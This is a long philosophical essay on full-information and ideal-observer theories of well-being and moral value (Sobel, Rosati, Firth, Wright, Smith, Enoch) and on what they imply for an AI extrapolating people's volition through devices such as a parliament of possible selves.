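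The adviser could instead live all three lives one after another, but each would affect how she experienced the next. After thirty years in Singapore, she would experience the convent as a retired executive who is used to a ringing phone. Ruth would enter it as a young engineer from Cork, and might experience it quite differently. Changing the order wouldn't help, because whichever life came first would still affect the others.

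Living one life could affect how an adviser experiences the next, much as one flavor of ice cream can affect the taste of another. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel describes how a careful taste test might work, in which people cleanse their palates between flavors, start each tasting equally hungry, and try the flavors in varying orders. Only amnesia would remove the effects of decades of experience, so Sobel's 1994 paper considers an adviser who lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the next as if it were the first, and recovers all the memories at the end.

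Until the memories return, nobody can compare the lives, because the nun knows only the convent and the executive knows only Singapore. Afterwards, one person remembers every life but no longer sees any of them as she did while living it. She remembers taking her vows, but also two lives in which she would have found vows absurd. In a post applying Sobel's objections to CEV, crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser explain that suddenly recalling a life may be very unlike living it, so the adviser might be unable to judge it properly.

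Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. Norlin explains her argument by contrasting two choices. Choosing licorice over peach ice cream doesn't change anyone's tastes. But a life devoted to sympathizing with other people, or spent in "resolute obtuseness", makes a person more or less sensitive. Normal people can fully appreciate one of these lives only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

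Shemmer thinks Rosati's argument succeeds against full-information accounts as philosophers usually state them, because the adviser would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time. Norlin is less convinced, and thinks the argument shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. People who have lived in two very different ways often say which they would rather return to. A former nun may remember her faith well enough to say that she was happier with it. But she makes that comparison as someone who has left, and a woman who stayed might make it differently.

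A theorist could require the adviser to know less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to advisers who know everything about a person's options, and that Rosati might accept an adviser who knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. This avoids requiring an impossible adviser, but it makes a person's good depend on the limits of their imagination. If Ruth could never grasp what convent life is like, her adviser couldn't either, and might advise against it even if Ruth would have flourished there.

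Sobel also suspects that losing and recovering so many lives might drive the adviser insane. Perhaps only someone very different from Ruth could stay sane. If so, stipulating that the adviser does would make it unclear why her wishes should determine what is good for Ruth. This is a serious problem if Ruth's good is defined as what she would want after the whole process. It is much less serious for an AI, which doesn't need to put anyone through that process.

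### Judging a life without living it

In comments on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky drops the assumption that the judge must have lived the lives. Instead, the AI works out a consistent set of values for Ruth and applies them to a model of the lives she might lead. Because nobody lives those lives, there are no memories of them to erase. Yudkowsky also has a moral reason for wanting the model to be abstract. A sufficiently detailed simulation of Ruth in Singapore might itself be a person, whom the AI had created just to see how her life went.

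Yudkowsky also doubts that the correct judgment of a life is always the one a person would make after leading it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea. The AI should know this, but that is no reason to give him heroin. On this approach, a person's possible future experiences are judged by their current values, including how much they now care about satisfying desires they would only acquire later.

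Daniel, who is considering adoption, currently values life as a parent at 2 and life without children at 6. If he adopted, he would value them at 9 and 1. Yudkowsky's approach doesn't give the future parent a vote. But Daniel may already care, as most people do, whether his future self gets what he wants. The 9 would then count to the extent that Daniel cares. This has an advantage over Pettigrew's weighted sum because the weight on the later values comes from Daniel, not the AI's designers. However, Daniel may never have considered how much weight he gives to the wishes of someone he might become.

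The philosopher Krister Bykvist takes nearly the opposite view in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. He holds that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. Daniel would value parenthood at 9 if he were a parent and childlessness at 6 if he stayed childless, so by this standard adopting is better for him, even though he doesn't want to adopt now.

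Bykvist can agree that heroin addiction is usually bad for people, because someone can crave a drug and hate the life that goes with it. A better test of Bykvist's principle would be a drug that left its users lying on a mattress, sincerely delighted with their lives. The principle seems to imply that such a life would be very good for them. On Yudkowsky's approach, a person who now finds the idea appalling can refuse. It is hard to say who is right, but the AI's designers would have to choose, and learning more about how the drug feels wouldn't settle the question.

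Yudkowsky admits that this approach moves part of the problem instead of solving it. The AI has to represent a person's concern for their future selves without taking on those selves' cravings at full strength, and he doesn't explain how. It also has to evaluate conscious experiences without having any. Yudkowsky has no good idea how to do this, and compares it to accurately modeling things getting wet "without modeling any water".

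Some defenders of full-information accounts think the adviser doesn't need the experiences. In a 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa argues that an adviser could assess a life from true statements about it, because knowing what something is like isn't evaluative in any important way. The speed-dating experiment gives this some support, since the women predicted their enjoyment fairly well from a single number. But that number came from someone who had met the man. The AI couldn't get such a rating for a kind of life nobody has led, such as one lasting a thousand years. It would have to work out the rating from what it knows about minds, and it isn't clear how much detail its model of such a person would need for the rating to be reliable, or how much would make the model itself a person.

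Errors of this kind do much less damage to CEV than to a definition of the good. If Ruth would hate the convent, a slightly wrong estimate of how much she would hate it probably won't affect the result.

### A parliament of selves

Even if an adviser could compare all the lives, she would still be an improved version of Ruth at some particular age. With full information, Ruth at 30 might want the career in Singapore, while Ruth at 60, with the same information, might want her younger self to stay near her father. They would disagree because people care about different things at different ages. Sobel calls this the "too many voices" objection.

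Listening only to Ruth at 43 would be arbitrary. Averaging the advice requires comparing how strongly the different Ruths want things, which is as hard as comparing the wishes of different people. Anyone who thinks all the Ruths would agree if they knew enough has to give a reason.

crazy88 and Muehlhauser propose a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of these versions become members of the parliament, where they vote on what the actual person should get and trade votes with one another.

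In a parliament of ten Daniels, suppose six never had children and four adopted. The six would vote against adoption and win. But each of the six rates adopting 4 points below not adopting (2 against 6), while each of the four rates it 8 points above (9 against 1). The four might therefore offer a deal in which Daniel adopts but stays in the neighborhood where his friends live, instead of moving near the better schools. If two of the childless Daniels accept, adoption wins by six votes to four. Each member only has to decide whether he thinks the deal is better, so nobody needs to know whether one Daniel's 8 is twice as much as another's 4.

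The parliament therefore produces an answer where Sobel saw only conflicting voices, and its members don't need amnesia because each has lived only one life. But the answer depends on who the members are. If seven Daniels were parents and three were childless, adoption would win without any deal. Yudkowsky considers the parliament the best model available and replies to Sobel that there can't be "too many voices", only as many as the available hardware can model. More hardware would let the AI include more Daniels, but it would still need a way to decide how many of them should be parents.

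crazy88 and Muehlhauser acknowledge other gaps. No member can compare his own life with all the others, so he may misjudge what is good or bad about it. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive them insane, members chosen at random might produce "a vote by the mad". And detailed simulations might be people to whom the AI's designers had obligations.

The parliament is hard to believe as a theory of value. It would be strange if staying in Cork were good for Ruth because some imaginary Ruths had traded votes over it. crazy88 and Muehlhauser concede that the parliament may not work as a definition, but say they would feel better informed about their own values if they learned how their parliaments had voted. That seems reasonable. If Daniel found out that nine in ten of his possible selves wanted him to adopt, he would learn something important about himself, even if he disagreed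 with them.

A commenter on their post asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when nobody accepts voting as a final solution to comparing different people's well-being. This is a good objection to treating the vote as the truth about what is best. But an AI could use the parliament more cautiously and act only on what nearly every version of a person wants. The exact number of seats would then matter less. This would fit the 2004 proposal, which leaves options open where people's later views are hard to predict.

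A theory of value might be compatible with some disagreement too. If half of the fully informed Ruths prefer Cork and half prefer Singapore, perhaps neither life is better for her. A definition of well-being may not have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head. This reply works only if the Ruths mostly agree when one life is clearly better.

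### Better off dead

Sobel objects that an adviser who has experienced lives far better than Ruth's might decide that Ruth would be better off dead. crazy88 and Muehlhauser compare this adviser to someone who has suffered severe mental damage in an accident. Such a person might be unable to judge their new life fairly, because it is so much harder than the one they remember. Similarly, the adviser might reject Ruth's life because it falls so far short of perfection, even if it is a good life. Even if death is sometimes good for a person, the worry is that an adviser used to perfection would recommend it for the wrong reason.

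The parliament doesn't clearly help, as crazy88 and Muehlhauser admit, because its members might all look down on the actual person in the same way.

Yudkowsky suspects that the adviser is making a familiar human mistake. According to prospect theory, which describes how people actually make choices, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they are now, and typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose the best possible life is worth 100, Ruth's life is worth 30 and being dead is worth 0. Ruth's life is worth having compared with being dead, but to an adviser who measures from the best possible life it is a loss of 70, which feels like −140 if losses count double.

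Yudkowsky would have the AI convert such judgments into values for the outcomes themselves. The AI would have to do this anyway to get a usable set of values, because people's judgments of gains and losses are inconsistent. It would then count Ruth's life as 30. It would also have an accurate model of how the actual Ruth reacts to things, so it could predict that an improvement to 40 would delight her.

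This would correct the mistake, but prospect theory alone doesn't explain why the adviser would choose death. Measured from 100, being dead is a loss of 100, which feels like −200 and is worse than −140. To prefer death, the adviser would also have to treat being dead as neutral, perhaps because the dead don't suffer from comparison. So the AI would need to check both how the adviser values death and what starting point the adviser measures from.

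Another commenter on the post thought that an adviser who knew how good life could be would want to raise Ruth to its own level, not kill her. The commenter added that this must be possible, since someone has already created the improved version of her. That doesn't follow, because an AI can predict what a better-informed Ruth would want without being able to turn the actual Ruth into her. If the AI could transform her, most people would presumably prefer that to being killed.

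Sobel's objection is more damaging to a theory of value than to a procedure. If something is good for Ruth because her adviser wants it for her, and the adviser wants her dead, the theorist can't call the advice a mistake without appealing to some other standard. An AI that uses the adviser only as evidence can treat that recommendation as a sign that something has gone wrong. It could check whether less drastically altered versions of Ruth agree, and refuse to act if they don't, but only if its designers build in that safeguard.

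### One fact, many vivid pictures

Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton all wanted the improved person to grasp the facts vividly, so that a hangover would weigh properly against the pleasure of drinking champagne the night before. In a 1988 paper on Brandt's definition of "good", the philosopher David Velleman pointed out that a person can represent the same fact vividly in many ways, and that these can have different effects on what the person wants.

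Suppose Ruth's father will need twenty hours of help a week. She could picture those hours blocked out on her sister's calendar, her father struggling for five minutes with a shirt button, or her father and sister laughing at the radio while they make lunch. All three pictures could be accurate and vivid. Ruth might stay in Cork if she pictured the shirt button, but feel free to leave if she pictured the lunch.

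The philosopher Neil Sinhababu has a theory that would explain this. Under his principle of "Amplification by Vividness", which Miyazono quotes, a desire has stronger effects the more vividly someone sees or imagines things they associate with its object. The principle is meant to explain procrastination, among other things. A student may care more about her degree than about a television program, but the program is in front of her and the degree is two years away. If Sinhababu is right, whoever chooses which pictures the adviser sees also has some control over which desires have the most effect.

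Whether making everything equally vivid is fair depends on how someone divides up the facts. If the father's care counts as one fact and each of Singapore's restaurants counts as a separate fact, Ruth will picture forty dinners and one shirt button. Her adviser could picture everything in every possible way, but would then have to combine forty reactions to the same fact. Brandt's instruction to represent information "in an ideally vivid way" doesn't explain how to combine them.

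The scoring model from Fred's boxes seems to avoid the problem, since it multiplies probabilities by values and vividness plays no part. But if the AI gets those values from how Ruth reacts to things, it has to decide how to present those things to her, or to its model of her.

So Velleman's point is a problem for an AI as well as for a theory of value, but an AI can present the same fact in many ways and see whether Ruth's preference changes. If she would stay in Cork whichever picture she saw, the choice of picture doesn't matter. If the shirt button would keep her there and the lunch would not, her preference isn't settled. A theory that defines Ruth's good by her reaction to one ideally vivid picture, by contrast, has to specify which picture that is.

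### Why listen to the adviser?

Rosati also argues that even a perfectly informed adviser might lack authority for the actual person. On Rosati's view, what is good for someone has to connect with what they care about. When a woman learns that her improved self would want something for her, this should matter to her somewhat, even if the thing itself doesn't appeal to her.

Full information may break that connection. Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her adviser would have to empathize with them, and might then want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy, she may care no more about this advice than a man who hates chocolate cares that an imaginary version of himself who loves it would order the pie. Shemmer gives a similar example of an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving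 theorems. That love has little to do with what would make the laborer's life good.

Railton answers that the adviser says what she wants for the actual person, not for herself. The mathematician can see that the laborer would be miserable with a page of equations and recommend something else. Shemmer objects that Railton doesn't explain how the adviser should make this adjustment. A man may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but only because he likes a clean path. The adviser's wishes for the laborer might be just as self-interested. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means trying to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what the account was supposed to define.

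An AI's designers face a version of this too, because they can't simply program the adviser to want what is good for Ruth. But they could specify something narrower, such as giving weight to her present values, as Yudkowsky suggests. This would work as an instruction even if it were wrong as a definition of benevolence.

Living so many lives might also give the adviser traits that the actual person would find repugnant. One of the lives open to Ruth might make her callous, and an adviser who had lived it could keep some of that callousness. But Rosati doesn't require the adviser to be the same person as Ruth in the ordinary sense. According to Shemmer, Rosati allows that the adviser has authority as long as the adviser's point of view addresses the concerns that led us to want a better-informed view.

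Those concerns can include ideals. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with their current motives, and so can't help someone who is asking what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among their current motives. The woman who hurts her friends may wish she were kinder, which would give her a reason to listen to an adviser with more empathy than she has. CEV's clause about the people we wished we were is much like this.

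Beaulieu's answer doesn't help if the woman is content to be unkind. Her adviser's wishes would then rest on a feeling she neither has nor wants. According to Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based accounts is that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be "completely alien" to their own. By that standard, her adviser's empathy doesn't make kindness good for her, though it may still be true that she should be kinder.

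Shemmer suggests a useful limit, which is that it must be possible in principle to justify the adviser's recommendations to the actual person, or at least to someone she has good reason to trust. Suppose Ruth's adviser undergoes a religious conversion, which the facts allow but don't require, and now wants Ruth to convert too. Ruth could know everything the adviser knows and still reasonably say no. But if the adviser wants her to refuse the post because the Singapore office is about to close, it can show her the evidence.

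## Firth's ideal observer: leaving moral facts out

Suppose Ruth's adviser tells her that going to Singapore would be unfair to her sister. Several philosophers explain what is right or good by what an informed person would want or approve of, but they exclude moral facts like this one from what that person knows.

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that when people call an act right, they mean roughly that any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can perfectly imagine what everyone involved is going through. He is also impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and otherwise like a normal human being. Kawall explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) that on theories of this kind, the observer's approval makes the act right. If the observer had to know which acts were right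 before he could approve of them, his approval couldn't be what made them right. Firth therefore explicitly left ethical facts out of the observer's knowledge.

Firth would not even limit the observer's knowledge to the *relevant* non-ethical facts. He argued that calling a fact irrelevant to whether an act is right just means that the observer would react the same way without it, so using "relevant" to define the observer would be circular. Brandt suggested finding the relevant facts by adding them one at a time and seeing which change the observer's reaction. Firth replied with the case of an engaged man who marries someone else. If the observer doesn't know about the engagement, he won't react to learning of the marriage, so the marriage will wrongly seem irrelevant.

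*The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell 2018) repairs Brandt's test by having the observer learn the facts in every possible order. In some orders the observer already knows about the engagement, so learning about the marriage changes the observer's reaction, and the marriage counts as relevant. The repaired test uses no moral terms. But it treats anything that changes the observer's reactions as relevant, so it would not exclude the novel Carlsmith describes, which turns its readers into egoists.

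Brandt barred evaluative language from his test of whether a desire survives repeated reflection, because he couldn't use "good" in a test meant to explain it. The ban also has a practical reason. If a counselor tells a miser that money isn't worth wanting, and the miser stops wanting it, this may show only that the miser respects the counselor.

Bernard Williams made a similar exclusion in his work on reasons for action. Before saying what someone has reason to do, he would correct their factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but not their moral mistakes. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams held that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. He argued that anyone who deliberates already has an interest in getting the facts right, whatever else they want, but that not everyone has an interest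 in being moral. Correcting people's moral views too would assume that morality gives everyone reasons, which Williams denied.

An adviser who knows no evaluative facts can still know a lot about morality. Ruth's adviser could know that her sister thinks it unfair of Ruth to go, that most of their neighbors agree, and what arguments they would give. Kelley's *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics* allows even theological facts. If God would punish extramarital sex with eternal torment, an informed person should take that into account, and it might well put them off. But the wrongness of extramarital sex could not be among the facts they consider, because Kelley wants to explain wrongness by how informed people would respond.

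### Two options, four assignments

A small example shows what goes wrong if the informed agent knows what is good. Suppose there are only two options, *a* and *b*, and we define an option as good if and only if the informed agent would want it. There are four possible assignments, since neither option could be good, only *a*, only *b*, or both. An assignment fits the definition if, when we suppose it is correct and tell the agent, the agent wants exactly the options we called good.

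| What we tell the agent | An obedient agent wants | A stubborn agent wants | A contrary agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is good | Neither (fits) | *a* | Both |
| Only *a* is good | *a* (fits) | *a* (fits) | *b* |
| Only *b* is good | *b* (fits) | *a* | *a* |
| Both are good | Both (fits) | *a* | Neither |

The obedient agent wants exactly what we say is good. All four assignments fit, so the definition doesn't determine which options are good. The stubborn agent ignores us and always wants *a*. Only one assignment fits, but we could have found it without telling the agent anything about goodness. The contrary agent wants exactly what we say is not good, so no assignment fits and the definition contradicts itself.

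Another agent might want *a* whatever we tell it, and want *b* as well only if we tell it that *a* is not good. What we tell this agent affects what it wants, but only the assignment on which *a* alone is good matches what the agent then wants. This result depends entirely on how the agent reacts to what it hears, which is a psychological fact. Someone who knew the agent's psychology could therefore work out the answer without first knowing what is good.

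### Wright's conditions

The circle seems to disappear if the agent knows only non-evaluative facts, but evaluative assumptions can also enter through the agent's other traits, such as impartiality or sensitivity. The philosopher Crispin Wright formulated conditions that would prevent this.

Wright started from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, they disagree about why. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes an act pious, which in the terms used so far means that the gods constitute piety. Socrates thinks the gods love the act because it is pious, which means that they track piety. Wright wanted to know when human judgment could constitute the facts it is about, as the gods' love does on Euthyphro's view.

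Wright's model is color. Perhaps a tomato is red because people judge it to be red when they see it under good conditions, which are normal eyesight, attention, and light like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. A red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room is a problem for this view, because it turns green when someone switches on the light to look at it. Wright therefore claimed only that judgment and color match while the good conditions actually hold.

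For people's best judgments to determine the facts in this way, Wright required four things:

1. Anyone who understands the concept can know, without investigating, that judgments made under the ideal conditions are correct.
2. The description of those conditions has real content, and doesn't just amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right".
3. Whether the conditions hold does not depend on the facts that the judgments are about.
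4. Nothing else explains better why the judgments match the facts.

The third condition is the most important here. Color seems to meet it, because we can check the light and someone's eyesight without knowing the color of the tomato. Shape doesn't meet it, because to judge whether a tabletop is square, a person has to look at it from several places while it keeps its shape, and whether it keeps its shape is itself a fact about shape.

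Wright thought moral concepts fail in the same way. Campbell quotes a 1988 passage in which Wright says that whether a moral belief is best "depends on antecedent truths" about moral status. An eighteenth-century traveler might be calm, well informed and have nothing to gain from slavery, yet see nothing wrong with it. We might say he is a bad judge because he is callous. But calling him callous means saying he cares less about the slaves' suffering than he should, and we can't know that without already knowing something about what is right.

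Firth's observer is more likely to meet the third condition, because people who disagree about slavery could still agree about whether someone is informed, calm and impartial. But it is doubtful whether he meets the first. Richard Henson objected in 1956 that he saw no reason to suppose the observer would approve of people being happy. We could add virtues until the observer's judgments became trustworthy, and Kawall discusses a version in which the observer is virtuous as well as omniscient. But then we would need to know what virtue is before we could say who qualifies. Jonathan Harrison compared adding virtues in this way to "rigging the election", because we would keep redefining the observer until he approved of what we already approve of.

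Campbell adds benevolence to the observer and accepts that our moral views influence the choice. An observer who cared only about the amount of grass in Mongolia would be a poor choice, because morality isn't about grass. Campbell wants to improve our concept of moral value, not analyze the one we have, so he thinks he may use our existing beliefs to settle roughly what morality is about. His account also avoids the circularity that Shemmer found in making Railton's adviser benevolent, because Campbell is defining moral value and can rely on a separate account of well-being. But he gives readers who care more about honor than welfare no reason to accept his observer.

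Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, leaves room for moral facts to depend on human attitudes. He compares truth with identity. One concept of identity covers both tables and numbers, but being the same table depends on continuity in space and time, while being the same number does not. Being true might likewise consist in different things in physics and in ethics. He sees little sense in the idea of a funny joke that no human being could ever appreciate, and many people would say the same about a moral truth that no careful person could ever recognize. In such areas, he suggests, truth may amount to "superassertibility", which means, roughly, that a claim is justified and would stay justified however much more we learned and however closely we examined it.

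This resembles the "knew more" clause, but Kelley's definition also requires stability. Something is good, relative to a person, if they would be drawn to it after considering enough facts that no further fact would reverse this. Kelley requires a stable motive, which a psychologist could in principle study, whereas Wright requires a stable justification, and we need moral standards to tell a good moral justification from a bad one.

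### Circles that explain without reducing

John McDowell and David Wiggins accept that an account of value may be circular without being worthless. In McDowell's version, a virtue *merits* admiration rather than merely causing it in the way a red surface causes certain visual experiences. Wiggins similarly connects what is good with what makes approval appropriate. Nobody can say when admiration is merited without making an evaluative judgment, so neither account reduces value to anything else.

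Such an account can still be informative. Someone who learns that a joke is funny if it merits amusement learns that humor has to do with laughing, not with length or profit, and that a joke can be funny even if an audience is too drunk to get it. Applying the account requires some sense of humor, which most people already have.

The word "merits" matters here because a good reason to admire someone need not make them admirable. If the devil offered to make you rich for admiring him, you would have a good reason to do so, but he would be no more admirable. Defining "admirable" as "what there is reason to admire" therefore requires separating the right kind of reason from the wrong kind, and philosophers have found it hard to do this without circularity. Campbell thinks talk of merit adds nothing once we have chosen the right observer, since whatever that observer admires will be what merits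 admiration. But choosing the right observer involves judging whose admiration counts, so this only postpones the question.

McDowell and Wiggins have a good defense of circular accounts as philosophy, but it doesn't help with options *a* and *b*, because the obedient agent fits all four assignments whether we call the biconditional a definition or an elucidation. Someone who already has a rough idea of what is good could use the account to refine it, but for a programmer who needed instructions for finding out what is good, it would be no more useful than the advice to make "good moves" in chess.

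### Zhuang's trilemma

Zhuang argues that Railton's account does not avoid the circle for intrinsic interests, even though it gives A+ complete factual information and does not mention any knowledge of value. Intrinsic interests are things that are good for a person without serving some further interest. Listening to music may be good in itself for David, the traveler who doesn't know about the festival near his apartment, whereas clear liquids are good for Lonnie only as a means to health.

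Zhuang's trilemma is that Railton's account either is circular, makes David's good depend too much on his present psychology to count as realist, or gives the actual David no reason to care.

The charge of circularity fails if facts about David settle what he would want, and Zhuang concedes at the end of the paper that realists might develop their view this way. The second charge depends on Railton's requirement, as Zhuang reports it, that the facts about a person's good be independent of our *opinions*. A nut allergy depends on a person's body, but not on their beliefs about nuts. David's capacity to enjoy music could likewise depend on facts about David, but not on his opinions. This would account for people who have never heard music but would love it, a case Zhuang presents as a difficulty.

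The third charge has more force, though not in every case. Railton asks what the informed David would want if he were about to take the actual David's place. If he would then be bored in the crowd for three hours, he would hardly recommend the festival. If he would be delighted after ten minutes, the actual David is like the person who has not yet tasted pineapple, and it seems natural to say going would be good for him. The hard cases arise when becoming informed gives the adviser a concern that the actual person could not come to share. Rosati had already questioned the adviser's authority in such cases, and the trilemma adds little to her argument.

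Zhuang makes a better point in reply to an objection. Readers find it obvious that Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to be healthy, but Zhuang thinks this is because they want to be healthy themselves. The account doesn't specify what Lonnie-Plus would want. If Zhuang is right, people imagining a fully informed adviser may supply their own idea of what is good, even though the theory is meant to leave such ideas out.

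### Is "cruel" a fact?

Leaving out evaluative facts also requires deciding which facts are evaluative. "The guard gave the prisoner no water until evening" can stay, but "what the guard did was wrong" must be left out. "The guard was cruel" is harder to classify, because it partly describes what he did and partly condemns it. Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "generous" and "cowardly" thick, and words such as "good" and "wrong", which describe very little, thin.

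Williams, who made the term well known, imagined a man who treats his wife badly and would not care even if he had all the facts and reasoned correctly. Williams denied that such a man has a reason to treat her better, but was willing to call him selfish and brutal. The man's informed self should know that he is brutal if this is a fact about how he behaves, but Firth and Brandt would have to keep it from him if it is a moral judgment.

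Some philosophers would separate the description in "cruel" from the condemnation. The informed person could then know that the husband hurts his wife and doesn't mind doing so, without knowing that this is bad. But it is hard to find a description that fits all and only the cruel acts. A dentist may cause pain without minding it, and a boxer hurts his opponent on purpose and enjoys winning, yet neither need be cruel. A woman who stops speaking to her mother for a month may be cruel without ever raising her voice. McDowell argued that someone who could not even imaginatively share the concern behind such a word might be unable to tell how to apply it to new cases. If so, removing the condemnation from "cruel" may not leave a description that picks out the same acts.

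This may matter less for Firth than it seems. His observer knows every detail of what the guard did, including that he laughed when the prisoner begged for water. If no two acts can differ in cruelty without differing in some such detail, the observer can lack the word "cruel" and still know every non-evaluative fact about any particular act. But without the word, he might not see what the guard has in common with the silent daughter, and seeing it could change his reaction to both.

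The observer also knows how people talk. He can predict that nearly everyone would call the guard cruel and that hardly anyone would call the dentist cruel. So it is hard to tell whether he knows that the guard was cruel or only that people would say so. An AI that learned about human life from what people write would face the same problem with every diary and news report it read.

### The coherent Caligula

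The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", a version of the Roman emperor whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. His desires do not conflict, he reasons flawlessly, and he may know every non-moral fact. Telling him more about his victims will not help, because he already knows exactly what it is like to be burned and chooses burning for that reason.

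Firth could reply that this Caligula is not an ideal observer because he is neither impartial nor otherwise normal. But Caligula would be impartial if he had no preference about who suffers, and then only the normality requirement would exclude him. Campbell points out that if an accident killed everyone except sadists, sadism would become normal. We could avoid this by defining "normal" as what is normal among human beings now, but then it seems to be luck that the standard is decent. David Lewis, whose own theory of value faced the same problem, worried that people might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze".

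Michael Smith hoped that full rationality would rule Caligula out. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that something is desirable only if everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would want it. Such desires must be well informed, coherent and suitably general. Caligula's seem to meet those requirements, so Smith added that ideal reasoners must also converge on the same desires. This had to include every possible ideal reasoner, even one who started out like Caligula, because agreement among actual people could be an accident. If everyone alive happened to want nothing but pleasure, other possible people might still agree on something else.

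Smith expected moral argument to produce this convergence. As people got better at arguing, their beliefs about what is desirable would come together, and their desires would follow their beliefs. But in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now thinks his argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, thinly disguised versions of the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each considers everything the other says, finds reasons to reject it, and ends up with a coherent set of beliefs and desires. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of them must have started from bad premises. But to say which one, we would already need to know what is desirable, which is what we were supposed to learn from the convergence. Smith had once tried to exclude reasoners guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but found he couldn't identify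 either without the same prior knowledge.

Smith now looks for an answer in the nature of agency. Some kinds of thing have a standard for what makes a good one. A good parasite, for instance, succeeds in feeding off its host. Smith thinks that agents have such a standard too, and that moral requirements on every reflective agent follow from it. But Caligula could admit that he was a defective agent and go on torturing people, just as we can admit that a tapeworm that fails to feed is a bad tapeworm without regretting it. Smith would have to show that this admission gives Caligula a reason to stop.

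Sharon Street accepts the result Smith wanted to avoid. She thinks reasons depend on what a person already values, so a perfectly coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture people and would be making no mistake. Kelley's theory also allows this, since any consistent desire could in principle turn out to be justified. Street argues that the result sounds worse than it is because we picture a human tyrant. The real Caligula presumably also wanted affection, admiration and safety, and with more knowledge he might have seen how badly cruelty served those wants. A being who cared only about other people's pain would be much stranger than any human we know of.

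Street's view also does not require anyone to tolerate him. His victims have good reason to fight back, and the rest of us, who value their lives, have reason to lock him up. We could also truthfully call him cruel, though he would have no reason to care.

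## Enoch's watch: does idealizing assume independent values?

Street thinks Caligula's reasons depend on what he values, but also that more knowledge might have changed his mind. Many subjectivists combine these ideas by counting only the desires a person would have if they knew more. But if going to Singapore is good for Ruth because she wants to go, it is not obvious why it should matter how much she knows about Singapore.

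Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, pressed this question with the example of a watch. It makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged, because a weak battery can make the watch wrong. But the watch can only be wrong because the time does not depend on it. Suppose instead that the watch's reading determined the time. If the hands stopped at ten past four, it would be ten past four until someone changed the battery. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Enoch says that "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", so nobody would need to charge the battery to keep the watch accurate.

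Informing a person before consulting their desires is like charging a watch's battery before reading the time. Realists who think desires track an independent good can easily explain why information helps. Subjectivists think desires make things good, so on their view the information seems to have nothing to correct. Enoch concludes that subjectivists who idealize either assume an independent value without admitting it or improve people's knowledge for no reason.

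Subjectivists can't easily go back to actual desires either. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Marrying him would be bad for her. Enoch thinks subjectivists have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but that doing so gives hopeless results in cases like hers. Informed desires give better results, but he thinks subjectivists have no good reason to use them.

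### Four possible answers

Enoch considers four ways to justify idealizing. The natural answer, as he calls it, is that information makes desires more reliable, just as a charged battery makes a watch more reliable. Only people who think desires track an independent value can give this answer.

Subjectivists might say instead that appealing to informed desires gives the right results. It implies that the marriage would be bad for the woman and that pineapple would be good for someone who would love it. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that many theories could give the same results, so subjectivists need a further reason to accept theirs. He thinks they start with actual desires, find that these give the wrong answers, and add the requirement of being informed only to correct those answers.

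Sobel doubts that subjectivists reason this way. Anyone rigging a theory to give particular answers would hardly choose a fully informed adviser, since critics often complain that nobody can know much about what such an adviser would want. This is a good reply to the charge of rigging, but subjectivists might still lack a justification for their theory.

David Lewis appealed to how people justify their choices. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires more afterward. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, perhaps without realizing it, that some things are good whatever anyone wants, and that imagining an option fully helps them find out whether it is one of them. Subjectivists think this belief is false, so they can't rely on a practice that depends on it, much as atheists would have trouble defending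 prayer as a way of getting advice.

Subjectivists could accept all this but reply that no independent values exist, even if our ordinary talk about value assumes them. They could propose that we keep most of what is useful in that talk by redefining a person's good as what they would want if they were informed. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute this revisionary view, although the view may have other problems. As Sobel points out, this is a large concession, because Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in this spirit.

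### The ice-cream test

Sobel defends idealization without relying on this concession. The experimenters in his ice-cream test can run it double-blind, so that nobody involved, including its designer, can steer the result. They vary the order of the flavors because someone who has just brushed their teeth might taste the first one mixed with toothpaste.

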